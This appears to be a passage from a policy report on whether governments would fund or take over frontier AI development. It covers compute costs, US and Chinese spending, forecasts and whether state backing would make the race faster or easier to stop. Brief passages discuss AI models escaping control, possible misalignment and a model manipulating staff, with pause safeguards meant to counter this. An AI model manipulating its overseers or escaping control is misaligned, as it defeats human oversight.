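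Jumping so far at once is also a problem. Developers normally make smaller trial runs before a large one, and each trial takes time no matter how many chips are available. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A project that went straight to 400 times the largest known run could waste the whole effort on a mistake that a smaller run would have revealed.

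Pooling the companies' compute provides a one-time gain. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a 3.5-fold gain equals about nine months of growth. The gain is also smaller when there are fewer companies to merge. Merging five equal developers gives five times the compute of the largest one, but merging two only doubles it. If rising costs left just two companies at the frontier, a national project would add less.

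### Priority and losses

A government with a large budget would have to wait for equipment behind buyers who had already ordered. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, as Fitzgerald reports.

Suppose next year's supply of chips and data centers is fixed, and companies have $730 billion to spend on it. If a government adds $244 billion, prices rise by a third. The government gets a quarter of the supply, and the companies get a quarter less than before for the same money.

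If its orders had priority, the government could take that quarter without driving up the price. The Manhattan Project had a top-priority rating that put its orders ahead of others, and the Defense Production Act could do much the same now. American officials could tell Nvidia whom to supply first, but they would have less power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where most of the chips are made. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might itself prompt a national project, could cut off the chips the project needs.

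A government can also keep spending on something that loses money. Companies are less able to do so, because the hyperscalers' capital spending now exceeds their operating cash flow and shareholders expect a return on what the companies have built. In a slump, a government willing to accept losses could become the largest buyer, but private spending would have to fall by about two-thirds before an Apollo-sized budget matched it. Investment can fall a long way, as it did after the telecoms boom.

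### What Washington spends now

The federal government spends far less than these sums on AI research. It invested about $3.3 billion outside defence in the 2025 financial year, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. Anthropic spends that much on compute in a month. In 2021, a national commission recommended $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion for 2026. CSIS argues that federal money serves a different purpose from the companies' money, because it supports early research that no single company would profit from. That is a good reason to increase federal funding, but funding this kind of research wouldn't produce a frontier model.

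The US government spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, and the four companies' capital spending of $730 billion is nearly three-quarters of that. An Apollo-sized AI programme would take a quarter of the defence budget, or about 3.5% of all federal spending. That would be affordable by the standards of the 1960s, when Apollo peaked at 4.4% of federal spending, according to investingLive (2026). Matching the companies would take over 10% of federal spending.

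The government ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion in 2025, and borrowing another $244 billion would increase it by around 14%. Congress could approve the money in an emergency. In ordinary times, its members would have to explain why taxpayers should buy data centers that investors are already paying for. Giving one project access to the companies' chips would cost much less, though it would be a far more drastic use of government power.

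### China's government has money but not chips

Almost no country but the US has private AI spending on this scale, as Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* points out, so other governments can more easily outspend their own companies. China's GDP is about 140 trillion yuan. An Apollo-sized share of that, 0.8%, would be 1.1 trillion yuan, somewhat more than the 932 billion Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026. The state already owns some of those companies, such as the telecoms operators.

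Actual plans are smaller. Bloomberg (2026) reported in June that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, noted that officials had mentioned the same total in January 2025 and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year. That is still more than two-fifths of what Chinese companies are investing this year. In July, China's economic planning agency gave a larger figure for computing networks, 4 trillion yuan by 2030, but expected companies to provide most of it, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

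Pooling its AI chips would help China more than extra money would. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity in June at 2,185 exaflops, or 2,185 billion billion operations per second. If that figure uses the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, it equals about 2.2 million H100s, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI alone six months earlier. A project that combined every AI chip in China would have had about as much compute as one American company. The government is connecting data centers across 31 provincial-level regions to a national platform, but so far that platform is a marketplace where many customers rent computing, and it doesn't combine the chips to train one model.

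China also gets less computing power for its money. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100 equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. A site like Colossus 2 probably costs nearer $30,000 per H100 equivalent. Horinger also uses over three times as much power per unit of computing.

The Chinese government seems readier to accept losses. Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, argues that China's way of financing AI may survive a downturn better than America's. But that tolerance also led local governments to build data centers that are underused, some of them with chips too weak for large language models. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* reports that a Communist Party journal criticised this in November and put server rack occupancy at 71.4%. China's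 money is also limited. Its total debt exceeded 300% of GDP in 2025, twice the 2008 level, according to USCC (2026), the commission that proposed the American project.

The tightest limit is still the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that a shortage of advanced memory could push Huawei's output of AI computing power down to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. It also estimates that if Washington allowed China to buy three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, they would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

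## How likely is a government-led project, and would cost be the cause?

A government that can afford to build frontier AI may still prefer to let companies do it. In 2025, Anderson-Samways and Delaney held a three-hour online workshop to estimate how likely the US government was to lead a frontier AI project. They knew of no earlier structured forecast on the subject.

### Eleven participants and one milestone

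Eleven of the 26 people invited took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on American AI policy who had worked at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two major AI companies.

The forecast was about the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times as fast. In principle, one could test this by giving some research teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the new system. The system would pass if judges who didn't know which teams had used it found the results equally good. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build such a system first, by the end of 2035. They estimated the chance that the government would lead the project, meaning that it would both acquire the model and control when training starts and stops.

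Their average answer was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also divided the total among five forms of government-led project and gave reasons for and against each:

| Form | Probability | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% | The government needn't pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
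| Contract with one company | 9% | The company gets funding and some legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government lab | 4% | It could hire researchers if officials banned private work | Government labs are far behind in chips and staff |
| Nationalization midway | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A military rival might make a breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build the system |

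The consortium matters most for the cost forecast because it accounts for about two-fifths of the 34% and could go ahead without the state paying for it. One participant pointed out that most of the other forms would need Congress to approve massive spending, whereas a consortium might need only coordination.

Participants gave a 46% chance that a government-led project, if there were one, would be controlled by the military or an intelligence agency. The main argument for military control was that national security would be the reason for the project.

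### How firm is the 34%?

Participants were very unsure. Each gave a range they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, the ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

Discussion barely changed the eleven forecasters' minds. They first made forecasts alone, then saw one another's numbers and reasons, looked at data on past American technologies, and talked. Eight raised their forecasts because of the historical data, but usually not by much. Differences in the first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the differences in the final ones. The average range grew slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. A different group of eleven might well have started with a different average and changed it just as little.

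Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave lower numbers. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite its 2025 estimate of a 13% chance that a government project will develop the first "transformative AI". On the Metaculus question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), 90 forecasters give a 10% chance that the developer of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be part of a government project. On another Metaculus question, 69 forecasters give a 12% chance that the developer will be part of a nationalized organization. A nationalized developer would presumably count as a government project too, so the 12% shouldn't be higher than the 10%. This small mismatch suggests that neither figure is precise to within a few points.

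The Metaculus questions cover every country and have no 2035 deadline, so their forecasts don't directly contradict the workshop. If anything, including other countries' governments should have raised the Metaculus figures.

No comparable workshop seems to have taken place since. In late 2025, a play-money market, *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, stood at 49% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. But it had only a handful of traders, and a single AI project in either country would count if it received $10 billion of government money, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in about three months.

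### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner was far more confident than any of these groups. His argument in *Situational Awareness* has five main premises:

1. AI will soon be able to do most mental work, and officials will eventually notice.
2. AI much smarter than people would be a decisive weapon. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and today's American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
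3. Companies can't stop Chinese spies from stealing such a model.
4. No company's chief executive should command a weapon of that kind.
5. Competing companies would rush past safety problems, and only a government could stop dangerous AI from spreading to other states and terrorists.

He concluded that the government would take charge, probably without formally nationalizing any company. Labs and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government, and the relationship could resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He thought the third premise was nearly enough by itself to support this conclusion, because proper security would require vetting and constantly monitoring staff and physically protecting data centers.

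Money comes in only after this decision, when Congress would have to approve the trillions of dollars that the project needed.

The obvious objection is that the first two premises also apply to electricity. Every modern army depends on it, yet private companies built much of the supply, and the armed forces buy it like any other customer. Governments usually guard the last few steps of making a weapon and leave the rest of the industry open. A foreign power that knows how to generate electricity may still be unable to build a stealth bomber. If a general AI model needs secret data and special software before it is useful in war, the government can protect those and leave the model's developer alone.

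Aschenbrenner's case is stronger if the model is dangerous without much further work, because a thief who stole it would then have most of the weapon. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, but The Cairo Review reports that the company's engineers were working inside the NSA, which suggests that the agency still needed help to turn the model into a tool.

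*Soft Nationalization* considers merging the AI industry under the government unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, and expects government control to grow by other means. It notes that, unlike nuclear research in the 1940s, the AI industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding, tens of thousands of participants and effects throughout the economy. The private funding makes a takeover harder because the government would have to compensate more investors and the companies need the government less.

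### His dates against December 2026

| Prediction | Aschenbrenner's date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings in over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Yes: OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that rate by August |
| Companies worth $10 trillion | 2025 or 2026 | Apparently not: Microsoft was worth $3.9 trillion in October |
| Officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Yes, and an advisory commission had proposed one in 2024 |
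| Developers train models on a $100 billion cluster | 2027 or 2028 | Not due yet |
| The government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No sign of it |

The prediction of a $100 billion cluster could be roughly right. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion would pay for a site of about 2.6 gigawatts, slightly larger than the one Microsoft plans to finish in 2028.

The political predictions have been less accurate so far. Officials have paid close attention to frontier AI, and The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn even mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. But officials' main actions in 2026 were to test models and restrict their use. The government's own computing projects were small compared with commercial ones. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes nine supercomputers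 planned for Energy Department laboratories with public and private funding. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each does the work of two and a half H100s, Solstice will have about a sixth of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late, so this doesn't refute him. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939, but the full American effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner also pointed to early 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to approving trillions of dollars within weeks. His prediction has two years left to come true, and it depends on a similar change in political mood.

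### State control in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how commercial AI racing might become state-backed. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field.

AI 2027 tells a story in which the Pentagon starts giving much more work to an AI company called OpenBrain in late 2026. In February 2027, an official mentions nationalizing the company, but advisers from the technology industry tell the president that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Chinese spies then steal OpenBrain's best model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By August, officials have a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take other companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. In October,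 the press learns that OpenBrain's newest model may be misaligned, and the government then puts several of its own employees on a committee that oversees the company. In one of the story's two endings, the United States also merges its leading AI projects.

OpenBrain runs short of computing power for experiments but never of money, and the merger is meant to give it more resources. Officials tighten control because they fear a misaligned model, a company with too much power, and job losses. In the story, Chinese developers can't get enough chips, and their government starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. By December 2026, the real Chinese government had done nothing as drastic.

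The workshop's question was so strict that even this story, which is known for heavy state involvement, would probably count as a private project. OpenBrain's AI makes research ten times as fast in June 2027, four months before government employees join the committee. At that point, OpenBrain would still be making its own decisions about training.

The authors pushed their forecast dates back in 2025, then moved them forward again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened its authors' forecasts slightly.

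In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimates to calculate that progress in AI was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecasts can change a lot in a few months. In August, even Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the speed-up due to AI would be smaller.

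Four workshop participants thought a government project was less likely if the tenfold milestone came within a few years, because officials would not act fast enough. New data centers take about two years to build, so a government that wanted to lead a project in 2027 would have to take charge of the chips and researchers that companies already have. Faster progress therefore also makes the need for public money a less likely reason for a government project.

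All this suggests that the 34% estimate is now too high for a project that meets both parts of the test. The events of 2026 made other forms of control look more likely, including one that three participants had expected, in which the government acquires a model after a company has built it.

### Security or cost?

Three workshop participants cited national security, especially the threat of China catching up, as a reason to expect a government project. Only one participant mentioned cost when discussing the overall question, and they saw it as a reason not to expect a government project, since the government probably wouldn't want to spend enough to compete with the companies.

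Anderson-Samways and Delaney call money "double-edged" because Congress might be unwilling to fund a project in ordinary times but could spend more than the whole industry after a shock. Outspending the industry has become less plausible since the workshop, now that four companies' capital spending equals nearly three-quarters of the American defence budget.

None of the Cairo Review's four triggers for tighter American control is a shortage of money, but cost could still be hidden behind one of them. One way to check is to imagine that training a frontier model cost a hundredth as much:

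| Trigger | What cheaper training would change |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | More groups could build the same model |
| Loss of visibility | Developers could hide a training run more easily |
| Military dependence | The military would have more suppliers |
| Geopolitical shock | A shortage of chips would hold China back less |

Three of the four problems would get worse, so high costs probably reduce the pressure for state control more than they add to it. Military dependence is the exception. If high costs leave only one or two suppliers, the Pentagon can't simply go elsewhere when a company refuses its terms. High costs also make control easier once a government wants it, because officials can find and guard a few enormous data centers but not thousands of small ones.

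The Cairo Review also lists five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures:

- an indispensable lab resists official guidance;
- a model causes a serious security or political incident;
- a war, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten access to computing power;
- American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with other priorities;
- Chinese labs come to rely on foreign computing or capital in ways that Beijing won't accept.

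The third and fifth conditions concern scarce resources, but mainly chips and who controls them. A developer that couldn't pay its bills would meet none of the five.

The confusion between cost and control comes partly from asking two questions at once. Parker and colleagues sort possible futures by who pays for training, while the workshop sorted them by who makes the decisions. Combining the two gives four cases:

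| | The company decides | The government decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Private money** | OpenAI and Anthropic today | A consortium that the government coordinates but doesn't fund |
| **Public money** | A developer with government-backed loans | A model that the government commissions from a contractor |

According to the cost forecast, developers will first move from private to public money and later lose control of their projects to the government. The security argument is that the government will take control directly, regardless of who pays for the work.

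### Making companies say yes

The strongest argument that cost would be a cause is that it affects how a developer responds when the government approaches it for other reasons. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 partly because the $200 million deal was so small compared with its sales. A developer that needed government money to buy next year's chips would have found it much harder to refuse.

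Two workshop participants thought companies might welcome a government contract because it would bring funding and perhaps legal protection, and because refusing might lead to harsher measures later. The Cairo Review adds that labs need the government's help with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets. Only the funding is strictly about money, but the other benefits also become more valuable as costs rise, because each new project is larger.

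An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a security shock that makes Washington want its own project. If the leading developers are rich, the shock leads to a government-led project 40% of the time. If they are short of money, it does so 70% of the time. Suppose also that they have a 25% chance of being short of money when the shock comes. The chance of a project is then

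0.40 × (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 19%

If developers never ran short of money, the chance of a government-led project would be 16%, so cost adds only three percentage points, although a shortage would make a project nearly twice as likely after a shock. The effect would be larger if the same event caused both the shock and the shortage. For example, a war over Taiwan would alarm Washington and could also ruin developers that depended on Taiwanese chips. If every shock came with a shortage of money, the chance would rise to 28%.

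Financial trouble at the labs could also lead to a government-led project. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the state take over the two companies if investors decide they aren't viable. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, they worry that a frontier model costs a great deal to train but may earn good money for only a few months before something better replaces it. Chinese open models are close behind, so customers have cheap alternatives. Schneier and Sanders think the labs would still be valuable to the public even if they failed as businesses.

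This is close to the forecast's logic, except that falling prices, as well as rising costs, cause the trouble. Anthropic's results don't fit this argument so far, because its customers pay several times what it costs to serve them. OpenAI's large losses and flat autumn revenue fit it better.

Other writers see a crash as an opportunity for government action. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to bail out the industry, they should own it afterwards. Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, interviewed Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who wants policies ready before a crisis so that officials don't improvise bad ones. But Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize AI companies without waiting for a crash, because he considers them dangerous. He complained that readers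 had mistaken his proposal for a bailout.

These proposals come from people outside government, so they are weak evidence of what officials would do. The workshop's estimates imply that such rescues are unlikely. Participants gave a 4% chance to a government lab, which would include a failing developer the government bought before the developer's final project began, and a 4% chance to nationalization, which would include a takeover midway through that project. Both figures cover takeovers for any reason.

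## Would state backing make the race faster, more hostile or easier to stop?

A government that took over a frontier developer or kept one in business might change how fast the race moved, how much rival states feared each other, and who could stop it. No government is known to have led a frontier project, so the evidence comes mostly from theory, crisis simulations, and how states have reacted to smaller steps.

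### Money that doesn't run out

A private developer must slow down if investors lose faith in it, while a government that believes it is in a race can keep paying, as Britain and France did with Concorde.

A government could also speed up development by merging companies. Pooling the chips of the five largest American developers would increase training compute by about as much as nine months of growth. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, lists several effects that could cancel this gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

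Ordinary public budgets are slow too. The order for the Genesis Mission gave the Energy Department 270 days to show that its platform worked. The first year's money would apparently come from existing funds, according to Science|Business' *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*. The White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission eight months after the order (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Anthropic spends $5 billion on compute in less than seven weeks. Congress can move much faster in an emergency, so this delay is better evidence about projects started in calm times than about those started after a shock.

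A merger would remove one reason to hurry by ending the rivalry between American companies. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because companies examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Amazon, for example, reportedly alerted officials to the workaround in Anthropic's Fable 5.

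Faster development can leave more time for caution. Forethought points out that a country with a longer lead can use part of it to pause, and Aschenbrenner recommended racing ahead partly for this reason. Suppose the United States is four months ahead of China and gains nine more by pooling its chips. It could pause for six months and still be seven months ahead. But if China merged its own developers in response and also gained nine months, the lead would shrink back to four months, and the same pause would put the United States behind.

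### Alarm abroad

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by supporters of a national project: that superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. If both are true, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival, particularly if the AI might disable the nuclear weapons that protect it from attack. The rival would then have a reason to strike data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with a limited attack that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war.

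Katzke and Futerman see few ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand the stakes, but the supporters themselves assume that it does. The project might stay secret, but it is probably too large for that. Or the rival might believe it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States might lose.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that a state would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. But they think war would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. A race would also make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

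A rival could respond with a project of its own instead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that an American national project would probably alarm other countries, and that China might join the arms race or threaten sabotage. Whether two states end up racing depends partly on what each expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too. These invented scores show what one state gains in each case:

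| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one half. The rival makes a similar estimate about the state, which falls if the state declares a national project and rises if inspections prove the state is holding back.

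The result changes if racing alone is worth 5, because the winner expects to dominate safely. Racing is then better by one point, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. RAND concludes in a game-theory report that incentives will keep favouring speed until countries have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the dangers. Roussel and Lauwaert (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The disagreement is largely about how bad winning could be. The more likely a rushed superintelligence is to escape control, the less a state gains by racing alone.

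There is little evidence so far that one country's project leads the other to copy it. The Genesis Mission was meant partly to restore American technological leadership over China, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*. A month after Trump announced it, China launched an AI system that can run research on more than 30 linked supercomputing centres. But The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) dates the underlying network to 2023, so China can't have built most of it in response to Genesis. The same article does describe Genesis as Washington's answer to China's "AI+" plan of August 2025, but each government may simply have wanted faster science.

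Rendall and colleagues also find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. They worry that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who feared falling behind more than they feared the technology wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American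 lead for an understanding with China. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Real governments may react to each other before either makes a $200 billion announcement. According to The Cairo Review, the biggest danger is that Washington and Beijing each see the other's partial measures as militarization. Chinese analysts already cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the work of Anthropic's engineers inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let a company's safety commitments override national security. American analysts often treat Chinese state steering as effectively nationalization, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry.

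Even safety measures can alarm a rival government. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing will probably see the Fable 5 shutdown mainly as a sign of how closely American labs and security agencies are connected. It adds that when American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, Chinese officials may take this as government policy. Gibbons (2026) also argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, has suggested an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate that could include China. Such a body would give both governments a place to discuss dangerous models before either decided it had to take control of its labs.

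### Fewer developers to persuade

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. They consider an American national project extremely dangerous, but they think centralizing development under the government might make a domestic halt simpler, because fewer developers would have to agree. They also think the project could switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt elsewhere.

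If five companies each had an 80% chance of agreeing to a pause, and each decided independently, all five would agree only 33% of the time. A single, equally cautious project would agree 80% of the time.

A merged project might be less cautious, however. Forethought warns that if officials justify a merger by the need to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment may be politically harder, even with a longer lead. In the example, merging would make a pause less likely if the single project's willingness to stop fell below 33%.

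Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out how such a project could prepare to stop, without taking a position on whether it should exist. The report gives it three priorities: keep assessing how hard it is to make powerful AI behave as intended, stay able to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Its seven safety features are:

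- fast, protected channels for reporting danger;
- rules for pausing;
- a board with binding authority;
- internal audits and a separate risk-monitoring team;
- a division that follows foreign projects and prepares for diplomacy;
- research on verifying international agreements;
- limits on what AI systems may do when they carry out research.

Under the pause rules, even a junior engineer could stop a training run by telling one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic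 crisis.

The project would need the board's permission at certain points even if nobody had raised an alarm, including the start and end of pretraining, the first use of a model inside the project, and any expansion of its access to computers or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for a much more advanced model, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

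The report's main argument for centralization is that one project could apply a single set of pause thresholds. Competing companies may loosen theirs if a less careful rival gets ahead, and Anthropic's safety policy explicitly allowed for this. But merging American companies wouldn't remove foreign competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of being overtaken could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when test results were inconclusive. The board would also need Congress to grant it legal authority, and a president in a hurry might not ask Congress to do so.

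A government can stop AI companies without merging them. A government order took Fable 5, a private company's model, off the market within hours, although stopping a secret training run would be harder because officials would first have to know about it. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

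### One project or several

Forethought's main objection to a single Western project is the power it would give to a few people. Competing companies have to sell good models to keep their customers, so the public gets access to those models. A single project could keep its best model to itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice misconduct, such as someone secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. The project would also be closer to the president than separate companies would be, which would increase the danger of a coup. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain.

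Barnett and Scher compare the dangers in a set of ratings based on their own judgment:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Coordinated worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project would make misuse less likely because fewer people would get dangerous models, but it would increase the danger of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. Loss of control would remain a high risk. Someone who thinks terrorists with AI are the main threat could therefore prefer one project, while someone more worried about dictatorship could prefer several.

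Forethought thinks it could be wrong about security, among other points. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If that is true, an American lead leaves little room for a pause, because China could steal the best model and continue from there. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies.

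How the projects are organized may matter more than how many there are. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only pretraining and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could continue separately but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a third possibility, a project shared between governments, which one Forethought note tentatively judges feasible. A shared project might cause less alarm abroad if it included the countries most likely to feel threatened.

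### Private developers with public guarantees

A government could instead guarantee the debts of several private developers without merging them. This is closer to the defence-industry model that The Cairo Review predicts for the United States, and it requires less political effort than a national project.

This arrangement could combine the disadvantages of private and state racing. The companies would still compete for customers, so each would fear losing ground if it paused. Investors would have less reason to hold them back, because the government would bear part of the financial risk. A foreign government might treat the guarantees as a national project even if officials had no say over training. In Barnett and Scher's terms, this could keep the danger of misuse high through competition between companies and also raise the danger of war between states.

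An agreement to stop would also be harder to check, because a company with a state guarantee might train its most dangerous model in the same data centers that serve its customers. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were, and companies would be reluctant to show them. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections, but that is because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

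Whether the guarantee made the race easier to stop would depend largely on what it covered. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion a year for chips and uses half of them for training. A six-month halt to training would leave it paying $5 billion for idle chips, unless it found customers for them. If the guarantee only repays lenders after a default, the developer bears that cost and has a reason to resist a halt. If it also covers idle chips during a halt that officials order, stopping becomes much cheaper for the developer. A government that offered every developer the same terms could halt all their training at once, so none would lose customers to a domestic rival that kept training.
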